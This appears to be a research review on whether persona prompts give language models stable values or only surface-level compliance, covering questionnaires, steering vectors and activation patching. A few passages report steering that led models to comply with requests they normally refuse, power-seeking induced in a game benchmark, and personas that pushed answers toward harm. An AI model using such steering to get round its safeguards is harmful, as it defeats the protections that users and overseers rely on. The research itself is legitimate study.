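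*LUDOBENCH* (2026), a study of the board game Ludo, found that a persona prompt can even shift behavior in the opposite direction from the one intended. When told to play safely, a Claude Haiku model chose capturing an opposing piece over making a safe move 88% of the time, up from 66%. Most persona instructions had weak effects, and the strongest effect came from a greedy persona with the concrete goal of moving its pieces home.

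### From learning styles to values

Some learning styles failed to carry over between games, but this doesn't show that value personas would fail too. A learning style is a preference for certain methods, and the best method for finding a faulty server may differ from the best one for finding a thief. A value is a goal that different actions serve in different situations. For example, a cautious person locks the door at home and questions an unusual payment at work. Counting the same four actions in every game would miss this kind of consistency.

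The finding about action words suggests a prediction for values. A persona that "checks every payment twice" should behave much the same in any story with payments, but may do nothing unusual in a story about a mountain hike. The effect of "puts safety first" should depend more on how the story portrays safety. If so, naming an action would make the shift more reliable in some scenarios but limit how widely it applies, and the shift would be weak evidence of a general concern for security. No published study seems to have compared these two kinds of value persona across scenarios.

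### Do personas keep their order?

*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) started the study of rank-order stability in simulated personas. The idea comes from research on human development, where psychologists ask whether the people who value tradition most at one age still do so years later. Kovač and colleagues compared personas across different conversations instead of across years.

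The researchers tested 21 models, including GPT-3.5 and members of the Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi and Qwen families. Each model played 60 characters from Tolkien's books and 50 real people. Each character first chatted briefly about grammar, jokes, poetry, history or chess, then answered the 40-item PVQ, with each item in a separate copy of the conversation. They ranked the characters on each value after each topic and correlated the rankings between topics.

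The most stable model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, had correlations of .43 for the fictional characters and .50 for the real people. Both are lower than those in the human studies Kovač and colleagues cite, which found correlations of .57 over two years of childhood and .66 over eight years of early adulthood. The order of the personas therefore changed more after a chat about chess than the order of the human participants did over those years.

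Some of this instability may come from random variation in characters' scores rather than from the topic. If that variation is as large as the real differences between characters, the expected correlation is only .50 even when the topic has no effect. Kovač and colleagues ran every topic five times, so they could check how well two runs on the same topic agree.

Noise doesn't explain the decline in longer conversations as easily. In Mixtral, the correlation fell from .42 after 3 messages to .15 after 43, while the order of the ten values within each character remained stable. The characters were drifting towards one stable profile that no longer distinguished, for example, Gandalf from a villain.

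The ranking of characters by their value scores also carried over only weakly to behaviour. In one task, the characters gave between 0 and 10 coins to beggars. In the more stable models, characters with higher benevolence scores gave more and those with higher power scores gave less, as expected, but the correlation with benevolence stayed below .3.

All of these models are old, and later work with GPT-4o found different results. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave models personas built from World Values Survey profiles and let them converse. By its strict criterion, only 1.9% of GPT-4o's personas drifted. The criterion compares a persona's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two, so it makes personas look somewhat more stable than they are. The personas still ended up different from their survey profiles, mostly shifting towards answers that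 emphasize survival. Since they hardly changed during the conversations, most of that shift must have happened when they began to talk.

*Stable Personas* (2026) shows how the order can survive while the size of a shift changes completely. It gave models personas with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms and measured them by self-report and by observer ratings. These are the average scores for one version of the prompt:

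| | Self-report | Observer rating |
|---|---|---|
| Default model | 14.7 | 2.2 |
| Low | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Moderate | 15.1 | 13.4 |
| High | 30.1 | 20.7 |

The three personas rank in the same order in both columns. But compared with the default model, the moderate persona raises the score by 0.4 points in self-reports and by 11.2 in observers' ratings, mainly because the default model's symptom score is far higher in self-reports than in observers' ratings. A correlation between the personas' scores would not show this difference.

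### One country, three tasks

Wedgwood and colleagues varied the scenario while keeping the question and the country fixed. For Egypt, for example, a model answered an Egyptian user, answered as an Egyptian, or predicted an Egyptian's answer. They used 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of language and country.

The shift and the alignment are both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift is the distance between the model's answer and its answer in English with no country specified. The alignment, in brackets, is how much closer the model's answer came to real respondents' answers.

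| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | .137 (−.005) | .166 (.007) | .193 (.031) | .261 (.073) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .105 (−.010) | .150 (.018) | .192 (.019) | .209 (.019) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .128 (.012) | .168 (.038) | .216 (.059) | .238 (.075) |
| Qwen3-235B | .128 (−.034) | .169 (−.007) | .216 (.020) | .255 (.034) |

In all four models, the size of the shift depended on the task, and the answers shifted most when the models predicted what a person would say. GPT-5.4 and Gemini came closer to the real answers when predicting than when playing the person in all 13 combinations, Qwen in 11 and Claude in 7. This gap between the persona and prediction columns suggests that playing a person involved more than reporting what such a person would say. The models apparently contained more information about people's values in these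 countries than their personas expressed.

The shifts themselves are harder to interpret because a distance can't be negative, so any random change in an answer counts as a shift, and each combination of prompt and question produced only one answer. Translating the question without naming a country moved GPT-5.4's answers by .137. The averages also don't show whether a persona and a prediction moved the answer to a given question in the same direction.

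### Value conflicts, pressure and changing baselines

Scenarios that force a choice between two values make a persona's priorities easier to see. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, wrote 36 such scenarios about public, professional and personal life. In one, a country plans a dam that will give it regional dominance but devastate its neighbours' ecosystems. Ten models responded, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-4o then rated how strongly each answer expressed a value on a scale from 1 to 6.

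Each model gave a neutral answer, an answer as someone on one side of the conflict, and an answer as someone on the other. In the dam scenario, the two sides were a national strategist and an environmentalist. The direction of the shift was very reliable. In 93 of the 100 model-value pairs, the supporter of the value scored highest, the neutral answer came second, and the opponent scored lowest. The gap between supporter and opponent averaged 2.46 points but varied by a factor of two across values, from 1.58 for security to 3.20 for power.

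Every scenario came with its own pair of roles, each written to favour one side, so this is not quite transfer. Another instruction, which did stay the same, told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as a person governed by a single supreme principle, followed by the name and definition of a value. The named value became the top priority in all 20 cases, including power, which had ranked ninth in GPT-5.2 and tenth in Qwen3-Max.

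Of all the results on values, this comes closest to showing that one persona works across many scenarios in fairly recent models. But the ranks pool all the scenarios, so the average could hide a few failures, and ranks don't measure the size of the shift. The prompt also defines the value, and the scenarios make the conflict obvious, so the model can easily tell which answer fits that value.

Scenarios also change the baseline score from which a persona's shift is measured. Without a persona, all ten models gave benevolence and tradition a higher priority in the conflicts than on the PVQ, and nine gave conformity a lower one. When Zhang and colleagues added time pressure and high stakes, security rose in all ten models, by 0.58 points on average. If a researcher compared a cautious persona under pressure with a model that had neither a persona nor pressure, those 0.58 points would look like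 an effect of the persona.

Some values also shift more than others. *Do LLMs Have Values?* varied four features of a situation (economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and hierarchy) at five levels each, for 625 situations. Power, stimulation and hedonism shifted most, and universalism and benevolence least. A benevolent persona might therefore look stable across situations because benevolence scores hardly change in any of them. Zhang and colleagues' results agree only partly. In their study, universalism held up well under negative framing, which invites criticism of a value, but it fell in eight of ten models when the researchers switched from the questionnaire to concrete conflicts.

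Retelling the same facts can also reverse a model's decisions. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) retold dilemmas to stress the values behind the option a model had not chosen. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B then changed their decisions in 36% to 47% of cases, compared with 18% to 22% after a simple paraphrase. None of these models had a persona, so if a model this small is given one and chooses differently in two stories, it may be no less stable than it would be without the persona.

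For these reasons, it makes sense to measure the shift separately in each scenario. The 36 conflicts would work well for this. A researcher could run each scenario with and without the same value persona, then estimate the average shift and its standard deviation across scenarios, as in the item-level treatment model. If the standard deviation were 0.8 points, the average over 36 scenarios would have a standard error of about 0.13. The researcher could also count the scenarios in which the persona moved the score in the wrong direction.

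### From surveys to chats and apps

In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) compared personas across surveys, essays, social media posts, single replies and short conversations. They tested Qwen2.5 32B, Ministral 8B and three Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each persona specified a mood, an occupation, a personality or a political stance, and GPT-4o judged which traits each text expressed.

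Inconsistency was measured by entropy, which is 0 if all of a persona's texts get the same label and 1 if they split evenly. Entropy rises quickly at first, so a happy persona that sounds happy in nine of ten texts scores .47. For Llama 3.3 70B, average entropy was .07 for mood, .23 for occupation, .27 for personality and .40 for political stance. Surveys, essays and posts gave more consistent results than chats. In chats, the traits a prompt assigned were not significantly more consistent than traits it didn't mention.

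That last result is less damaging than it sounds. Reusens and colleagues counted a neutral text as inconsistent, but a conservative persona can discuss favourite songs without mentioning politics and still be conservative. The unassigned traits were also a demanding comparison, because these models sound cheerful and agreeable by default and so can score as consistent on such traits without any help from a persona.

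Much newer models keep to their personas fairly well even when the medium changes. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hid one trait among hundreds of details in a profile and gave the model everyday errands that never mention that trait. A vegan persona, for example, chooses dishes in a survey, discusses dinner with an assistant that keeps suggesting fish, and orders food on a website and in a desktop app. The scenario stays roughly the same across these tasks, so they mainly test a change of medium.

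Six OpenAI models completed 140 such errands in all four media. GPT-6 Astra acted in character in 80% to 89% of errands in each medium. It did so in all four media for 64.3% of errands, compared with 37.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. If Astra's failures in the four media were unrelated, it would pass all four only 52% of the time, so some errands were consistently easier for it than others.

Traits related to values and motivation were among the most stable. Across the models tested, which also included Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, their median pass rate was 86% in surveys, 88% in chats, 86% on websites and 74% in apps. For food preferences, the median pass rate fell from 81% in surveys to 49% in chats, where the other speaker pushed for a different choice.

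A choice passes if it fits the persona, even if the persona didn't cause it. For example, a model that is helpful by default will pass many errands designed for a benevolent persona. Running the same errands without the profile would show how many of these choices the persona changed, and whether it changed as many in the app as in the survey.

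## Evidence from inside the model

A persona may change a model's ratings, replies and choices, but the outputs alone can't show whether a single internal change caused all these changes. The factor model can only infer a latent trait from the answers. With an open-weight model, researchers can look directly for an internal quantity that corresponds to the trait, alter it and see which outputs change.

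### Finding a direction and adding it

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which it updates at every layer. In Qwen2.5-7B the list has 3,584 numbers. A direction is a pattern of increases and decreases across the list, and researchers usually find one by subtracting one average list from another. Suppose the list had only three numbers, which averaged (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) while a model wrote benevolent replies and (1.2, 0.5, 1.4) while it wrote other replies. The benevolence direction would be the difference, (0.8, 0, −0.4).

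Steering means adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model answers, without changing the prompt or weights. If the answers become more benevolent, the direction affects the output. Steering is a necessary second step because a direction that separates two kinds of text may have little effect when added. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relationship between the size of the difference and how well the direction steered.

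Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) used this method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B for traits such as evil and sycophancy. Adding a trait's vector made the models display the trait. System prompts that encouraged a trait also activated its vector before the reply began, and the strength of the activation predicted how the model would reply.

So a prompt can set the strength of an internal vector that can change behaviour, which is much of what is needed to show that the value shift is a stable trait. But the prompt also changes many other activations, and those might produce the answers instead. To show that the prompt works through the vector, a researcher would have to block the vector and check that the prompt's effect disappears.

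### What a value prompt adds

Han, Lim and colleagues (*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, 2026) asked whether a model uses the same internal directions to express a value when prompted as when unprompted. They mainly studied Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B) and Llama 3.1 8B. The models answered 26,334 real user queries, once without a system prompt and once with a prompt stating and defining one of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to sort the replies by whether they expressed the value, then subtracted the activations for one group from those for the other to get an unprompted and a prompted vector for each value.

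The two vectors for a value partly overlapped. To isolate what was unique to each, the researchers removed the part that pointed along the other. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B with all four versions. The table shows the average rise in the target value's score over ten values and five languages:

| Vector added | Ratings on the PVQ (6-point scale) | Free-text answers to the PVQ (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
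| Unprompted | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Unique to unprompted | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Unique to prompted | 1.62 | 0.52 |

The part unique to the prompted vector kept 73% of the full vector's effect on ratings but only 50% of its effect on free text. For the unprompted vector, the figures were 27% and 49%. Much of what a value prompt adds therefore seems to affect ratings more than free text, as we would expect from surface-level compliance. But the comparison is rough because the researchers used PVQ scores to choose the layer and strength of steering, and even the free-text answers were about PVQ items.

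The shared part looks more like a value. The ten shared directions fell roughly into the order of Schwartz's circle, while the differences between prompted and unprompted vectors did not. Steering towards power also increased power-seeking and ethical violations in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games, and steering towards benevolence reduced both. The fact that the same direction changes both questionnaire ratings and choices in a game is good evidence for a common cause.

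Han, Lim and colleagues subtracted each value's unprompted vector from its prompted one and found that the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of .48. Adding the average difference made models follow instructions more often, even in translation and in response to requests they are normally trained to refuse. They interpret this shared direction as a general mechanism for complying with prompts.

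Some of this may come from how the vectors were built. Under a value prompt, replies that express the value also follow the instruction, and the rest don't. Subtracting one group from the other therefore captures instruction-following as well as the value. A persona study that finds "the security direction" this way may have found a mixture of the two.

### Directions that work for the wrong reason

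A vector can also steer a value successfully without representing it. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 20 values with several methods and compared the angles between them with Schwartz's circle. In the base version of Qwen3.5 9B (before instruction tuning), vectors found by simple subtraction matched the circle with a rank correlation of .46. Vectors optimized to produce the desired answers reached only .03 to .12, although they raised the target value about as well.

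Steering with the better-organized vectors tended to raise neighbouring values and lower opposite ones, while the optimized vectors affected other values less predictably. The optimized vectors are something like an item artifact inside the model, since they produce the right answers without the changes in other values that the theory predicts. The match with the circle also weakened after instruction tuning, from .46 to .24 for simple subtraction. This matters because persona prompts are mostly used with instruction-tuned models.

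### One construct, two sets of directions

The closest existing test of a common cause concerns risk-taking. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B while each model either filled in questionnaires or made risky choices. The choices were how many cards to turn over in one game and how far to pump up a balloon in another. They built the steering directions from several sources and counted an effect only if it clearly exceeded that of random directions.

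| Source of the direction | Tests in which self-report moved | Tests in which behaviour moved |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person or a broad personality profile | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| The model's own risky and cautious choices | Weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |

Descriptions of a person, the closest thing here to a persona prompt, changed only what the models reported about themselves. The methods ranked in a similar order under prompting. The task instructions seemed to change both self-reports and behaviour, but when Kocielnik and colleagues removed surface cues, such as a preference for larger quantities, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. They could also make a model report more appetite for risk while taking fewer risks, or the reverse, by combining a self-report direction with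 a behaviour direction of opposite sign. This worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

In these four models, the shift in self-reported risk-taking looks coherent, but its internal cause differs from that of risk-taking behaviour. The behaviour doesn't reflect a general trait either, since a direction built from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other.

The result for altruism is more favourable. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) extracted an altruism vector from Qwen2.5-7B's replies to moral dilemmas. In a game where the model could keep all of $100, it gave away an average of $15 without steering and up to $55 with the vector added. But giving money to a stranger is almost the definition of altruism, so this game has a strong construct cue of its own.

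In one game, the model played with a partner who had previously betrayed its trust. Steering with their forgiveness vector led the model to give explanations that a GPT-4.1-mini judge rated as more forgiving, but also to entrust the partner with less money. The steered model tended to recommend rebuilding confidence with small, cautious payments. That might be a reasonable kind of forgiveness, but a study that scored only the explanations would have missed the change in behaviour.

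### From one questionnaire to six others

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* tested 14 Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using personas based on Taiwanese students. The students had completed seven questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, mood, personality and loneliness, and each persona was built from one student's answers to one questionnaire.

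Larger models recovered the human pattern well. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 14B, the correlations between the 16 subscales tracked the human ones (r = .81). They were also too strong, with a slope of 1.53, so a difference of .20 between two human correlations became about .31 in the model. Measurement noise, which weakens human correlations, explained only part of this exaggeration in the larger models.

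The researchers trained a regression to predict students' answers from the activations just before the model answered, to find out where the inference happens. The regression worked at all the layers they sampled, from the middle of the network towards the end (layers 12 to 24 in Llama 3 8B). The correlations between its predictions had slopes of 1.38 to 1.77 across nine models. Even for the small Qwen2.5 0.5B, the slope was 1.47, compared with only 0.52 for the model's actual answers. At first sight, this suggests that the small model's activations contain the structure but its answers don't reflect it.

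The regression itself could have learned that lonely students are less satisfied with life, even if the model had never connected the two. It was trained on real students, and the activations must contain traces of each student's answers on one questionnaire because those answers are in the prompt. The researchers' simulation also showed that noise could raise the regression's slope to about 1.5 when the true slope was 1.

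In a second test, which depends less on the regression, the researchers filled the prompt with the highest or lowest possible answers for each subscale and took the difference in activations. The similarities between the 16 resulting directions matched the human correlations at .66 in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 14B, but at no more than .14 in any base model. Yet the base version of Qwen2.5 14B still exaggerated the human correlations in its answers, with a slope of 1.28. A model can apparently give structured answers without this internal arrangement, or with one that the method can't detect. Steering along such directions gave inconsistent results, and the researchers state that they have not shown that the directions produce the answers.

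### Does a persona prompt select a character?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a broader theory that would make stable shifts likely. In this theory, a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. The paper cites evidence that the same persona vectors are involved whether a prompt or further training changes the model's character. Anthropic also describes an "Assistant Axis", a single direction linked to Assistant-like behaviour, in several open-weight models.

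If a persona prompt simply selected another character, that character's values should affect everything the model did. Marks and colleagues also discuss the possibility that one character is acting as another. A model prompted to be a soldier, for example, might be the Assistant playing a soldier. The questionnaire answers would then be the soldier's, while decisions that didn't seem part of the performance could remain the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their theory explains, and they warn that current methods may be best at finding exactly the kinds of representations that support it.

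*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests how deeply a model adopts a character, but only from its outputs. It scores, from 0 to 1, how fully the model speaks as the persona (identity) and how far its answers to value-laden questions shift towards harm (value drift). GPT-4.1 scored .99 for identity and .64 for value drift when a prompt told it that it was Lord Voldemort and should answer in character. When the prompt said only "You are Lord Voldemort", identity was still .85, but value drift was .18.

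Most of the value shift thus depended on the instruction to stay in character, as we would expect if compliance accounts for much of a persona's effect. Models also differed widely, with identity scores under the system prompt of .96 for Llama 3.3 70B and .35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The drift score measures only movement towards harm, so it is of little use for studying admirable personas. A Marie Curie persona scored high on identity and near zero on drift, but a model that had truly become more benevolent would have scored the same.

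### An intervention that could separate the explanations

A direction that moves many security items could encode at least three things: what the item is about, how a cautious person fills in questionnaires, or a general concern for security. The simple program described earlier multiplied an item's relevance to security by the persona's expected caution. Raising the relevance would push a cautious persona's rating up and a reckless persona's rating down, whereas raising the caution would push both up. Steering under two opposite personas can therefore identify the first kind of direction, and a task without construct cues can separate the other two:

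| The direction encodes | Cautious persona's rating | Reckless persona's rating | Decision on an unusual payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the item is about | Rises | Falls | Depends on the persona |
| How cautious people fill in questionnaires | Rises | Rises | No change |
| General concern for security | Rises | Rises | More careful |

Adding a direction shows only what it can do. To find out whether the persona prompt actually uses it, the researcher should run the model with the persona but hold the direction at its level without the persona:

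> new activation = activation − (level with persona − level without persona) × direction

The direction is scaled to length 1, and its level is how far the activations extend along it. The researcher would find the direction using half of the security items, then test it on the other half, on reworded items without obvious cues, and on payment requests.

Suppose the persona normally raises ratings on new items by 1.0 point and payment refusals from 20% to 50%. If holding the direction fixed reduces these effects to 0.2 points and 6 percentage points, the direction accounts for 80% of both, which would strongly support a common cause. If the rating shift disappears but refusals stay at 50%, the two effects have separate causes. If the persona never changed refusals, the direction explains only the shift in questionnaire ratings.

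A related technique, activation patching, copies activations from one run of a model into another. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, used it on factual questions in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Early layers turned the persona word into a richer representation, and attention in the middle layers passed it on to influence the answer. Holding a direction fixed at one late layer could therefore miss much of a persona's effect, but doing so at every layer might leave the model unable to answer. The experiment therefore needs random directions as a control, and ratings on unrelated items.

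The steering half of the experiment may be difficult because the persona prompt might override the steering. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), steering changed forced-choice personality answers, but the effect vanished when the system prompt contained a character description. A direction could therefore appear to have no effect under either persona. Holding the direction fixed avoids part of this problem because it tests the persona's own effect instead of adding a competing one.

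## What a failed test would show about surface-level compliance

Surface-level compliance means giving the answers a persona calls for where the test makes them recognisable, without a matching change elsewhere. If a persona fails a test of invariance, it is tempting to conclude that the model was only complying. The argument has four steps:

1. A disposition affects everything that measures it, in line with the loadings.
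2. The persona prompt didn't shift the items in line with their loadings.
3. Therefore, the prompt didn't change a disposition.
4. Therefore, the answers are surface-level compliance.

The retired officer's security score rose only because of the item about a strong state, so by this argument his concern for security is just a performance.

The third step is too strong, because the prompt could have changed a disposition and also affected some items directly, just as an antidepressant can relieve depression and cause insomnia. The last step needs evidence that a questionnaire can't provide, because calling the change surface-level compliance is partly a claim about what stays the same outside the questionnaire. The first two steps are also open to objections.

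### Dispositions that depend on the situation

People express their traits differently at different times. According to *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), an extraverted person may be especially sociable among friends but assertive or even aggressive in a negotiation. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites intraclass correlations of .18 to .33 for people's momentary expressions of the Big Five. This means that differences between people account for 18 to 33 percent of the variance, and at least two thirds is variation within the same person from moment to moment.

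Mischel and Shoda (1995) argue in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* that some of this variation is part of a person's personality and not just noise. Their evidence comes from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where researchers observed each child for an average of 167 hours. They recorded verbal aggression in five situations: when another child teased or threatened the child, when another child made a friendly approach, and when an adult praised, warned or punished the child. They then compared each child's score with other children's scores in the same situation, to control for some situations provoking nearly everyone.

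If children differed only in their general level of aggression, the remaining ups and downs would be random, so they wouldn't recur. To check this, Mischel and Shoda calculated each child's profile twice, from separate sets of occasions. One child was much more aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. This child's two profiles correlated at .89, and a second child's at .49. Mischel and Shoda present these two children as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how stable the typical child's profile was. They call such regularities "if–then" patterns, in which a child does X if A happens but Y if B happens.

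A persona could have if–then patterns too. Harry and Feng write behaviour as a stable level, plus a response to the situation, plus noise. If a persona changes the first two, then:

> shift in an item = change in the stable level + change in the response to that item's situation

This has the same form as Halpin and Gilbert's equation, in which anything specific to an item counts as differential item functioning (DIF). An analysis of one questionnaire therefore can't tell an if–then pattern from an item artifact. The difference is that an if–then pattern should recur in new material. In this invented example, a cautious persona's shift in security is measured in two sets of stories:

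| Situation | First set | Second set, pattern recurs | Second set, pattern doesn't recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks for money | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| A friend is in danger | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| A superior gives an order | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| An investment could fail | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| A rule is inconvenient | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with first set | | .95 | −.04 |

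The average shift is the same in all three columns, and the persona's shifts in the first set are equally uneven regardless of the results in the second. Only the profile in the middle column supports the defence that the persona has a coherent character with its own sensitivities.

The second set has to use different stories. A model that reacts to the word "safety" in one item will probably react to it again, so repeating the same test can produce a stable profile even when the profile is an item artifact. The camp study defined its situations by psychological features, such as teasing by another child, which could occur during many activities. A persona study would likewise need several unrelated stories in which a stranger asks for money.

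The pattern also has to be specific to the persona. If the nurse, artist and soldier personas all make the model more cautious about strangers, the cause may be having any persona at all. Subtracting the other personas' average shift would remove this shared part, just as the camp researchers subtracted the average reaction to each situation.

There is little evidence so far that personas behave this way. According to Harry and Feng, *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) found that 72% to 74% of the variance in Reddit users' trait-related language lay within persons, but that language models with persona prompts didn't follow the changes that context produced. Harry and Feng also cite work in which agents expressed the same personality prompt differently in four conversational settings. Those differences are not enough, because random variation or an artifact would also produce them.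 Wang and colleagues' three text games would allow a rough test, because each game had seven versions. A researcher could calculate each persona's profile from some versions and check whether it recurs in the others, although three games give a very short profile.

### The questionnaire may be at fault

Human values also fail scalar invariance, and nobody concludes that whole nations are pretending to have values. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) on 53,472 people, the same human data that Rozen and colleagues used as their benchmark. They analysed the 19 values in four groups and obtained these values of the comparative fit index (CFI):

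| Values | Same factor pattern | Equal loadings | Equal loadings and intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | .953 | .947 | .877 |
| Openness to change | .941 | .930 | .823 |
| Conservation | .940 | .933 | .865 |
| Self-enhancement | .941 | .923 | .803 |

Requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by between .068 and .120, while the usual limit is a drop of .01. Schwartz and Cieciuch had expected this because a model this complex rarely passes in so many groups. They warn against comparing the groups' average scores but still consider the questionnaire sound for comparing how values relate to other things.

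Shorter versions have similar problems. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reviews work by Davidov and colleagues on the 21-item version. They could distinguish only seven values instead of ten, and those seven had equal loadings across countries but not equal intercepts. A 57-item version did better in eight countries, where 10 of the 19 values passed the scalar test.

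All 19 values passed when the analysts required the loadings and intercepts to be only approximately equal across countries. This method assumes that differences between countries average zero and have a small variance. With a variance of 0.01, for example, about 95% of the differences would be smaller than 0.2. So nine values failed the exact test because of differences small enough to tolerate, and a persona might fail one for the same reason.

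Some failures come from the wording of the questionnaire. Of the three achievement items in the PVQ-RR, the two about having ambitions and being successful are closer in meaning to each other than to the third, which is about having one's achievements recognized. Schwartz and Cieciuch had to allow for this similarity in 13 of the 49 groups to get an acceptable model fit. If a persona raised scores on only those two items, the shift would look like an artifact, even though people's answers also link them.

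This objection has limits, because a persona study avoids several difficulties of cross-national research. The model, language and items are the same in both conditions, so translation can't explain the failure. A researcher can also check whether the same item fails with other personas. If the item about a strong state fails with a nurse, an artist and a soldier, the item is probably the cause, but if it fails only with the officer, the cause is more likely to be something about officers.

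A failed test may affect some conclusions and not others. When Yang and Ma allowed for non-invariance in the survey on trust in scientists, the overall order of countries barely changed, but a negative association between trust and populist attitudes towards science disappeared. Similarly, if a persona fails the test, the direction of its value shift might still hold even if the shift's size or correlations are unreliable.

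*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) gives two explanations for a failure of invariance, a flawed test or a construct that differs between the two groups, and neither is surface-level compliance.

### A good actor would fail too

An uneven shift across security items can be a sign of accuracy. If real soldiers want a strong state but accept personal danger, a model that raised its ratings of every security item equally would portray a soldier less accurately than one that mainly raised its ratings of items about the state.

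Human data can test this defence. If real soldiers and nurses with equal concern for security differ on the strong-state item by a similar amount, the personas have reproduced a real difference. The defence is weaker if the human and persona patterns disagree, as they did for DIF between men and women in *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*.

Even a perfect match wouldn't establish a disposition, because people can produce the right pattern of large and small changes on request. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever*, participants completed a work-style questionnaire as if applying to be a security guard, an insurance clerk and a software developer. The researchers chose jobs that require different personalities and scored each attempt roughly by its correlation with the ideal profile for the job. Someone who did well had changed some answers a lot and others very little, without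 taking on the personality they portrayed. Accurate role-play is therefore evidence against the shift being an artifact, but the shift could still be only a performance.

### What the prompt leaves open

A prompt such as "answer as a nurse" doesn't mention adventure, wealth or national defence, so the model has to fill in the rest, perhaps with a stereotype or with its default answers. The answer to an item may stay the same simply because the prompt gave the model no reason to change it.

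Adding information to the persona prompt in steps can help show whether the test failed because the prompt had too little detail. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė started with no profile, then gave only gender and age, and then added further details. For a value persona, each step could add a fact about how the person deals with risk at home, at work or in politics. If the shift across security items becomes more even, the original prompt had too little detail. If the same items still don't move, a lack of detail is unlikely to explain the failure.

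A more detailed persona prompt also reveals more answers, so a researcher should check whether the model is just copying them. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* checked this with prompts containing a person's answers to a whole questionnaire. The model's correlations between subscales from that questionnaire were not systematically closer to the human correlations than those for other pairs of subscales, so copying probably didn't explain the match.

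A persona prompt's lack of detail can explain failures only on values the prompt leaves open. A persona "who puts safety and order above everything else" may have any attitude to wealth, but the prompt makes its attitude to safety clear. If the answers to half of the security items don't shift, missing biographical details can't explain why.

### Four causes under one name

At least four different causes can produce an uneven or misleading shift, but the last step of the argument treats surface-level compliance as the only alternative to a disposition. The model may match cues in the items to the persona. It may favour one end of the scale whatever the item is about. It may apply a stereotype of the group on particular topics. Or its training may override the persona in some situations, for example when a request looks harmful.

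The table shows the pattern we would expect if each cause acted alone, with a general change in disposition for comparison. It assumes the persona calls for more of the trait, so a shift toward the persona raises ratings on ordinary items and lowers them on reverse-keyed ones.

| Cause | Ordinary items | Reverse-keyed items | Cue-reduced items | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching construct cues | Rise most where the construct is most obvious | Fall if the construct is obvious | Barely move | Change only where the scenario makes the value obvious |
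| Response bias towards high ratings | All rise, even for opposing values | Rise | Rise as much as the originals | No change without a rating scale |
| Group stereotype | Rise on a few topics | Fall on the same topics | Still move if the topic is the same | Change on those topics only |
| Trained defaults | Rise, except where a default is strong | Fall, with similar exceptions | Much like the originals | Change in some kinds of scenario, but not where the default takes over |
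| General disposition | Rise in line with loadings | Fall in line with loadings | Still move | Change wherever the value matters |

Only cue matching closely fits the definition of surface-level compliance. Response bias isn't compliance with the persona, because the answers don't depend on what the persona calls for. A stereotype may carry over quite well to other tasks, so that a soldier persona who favours a strong state on a questionnaire also argues for military spending in an essay. That disposition is narrow and perhaps inaccurate, but it isn't surface-level, because it affects more than the questionnaire answers.

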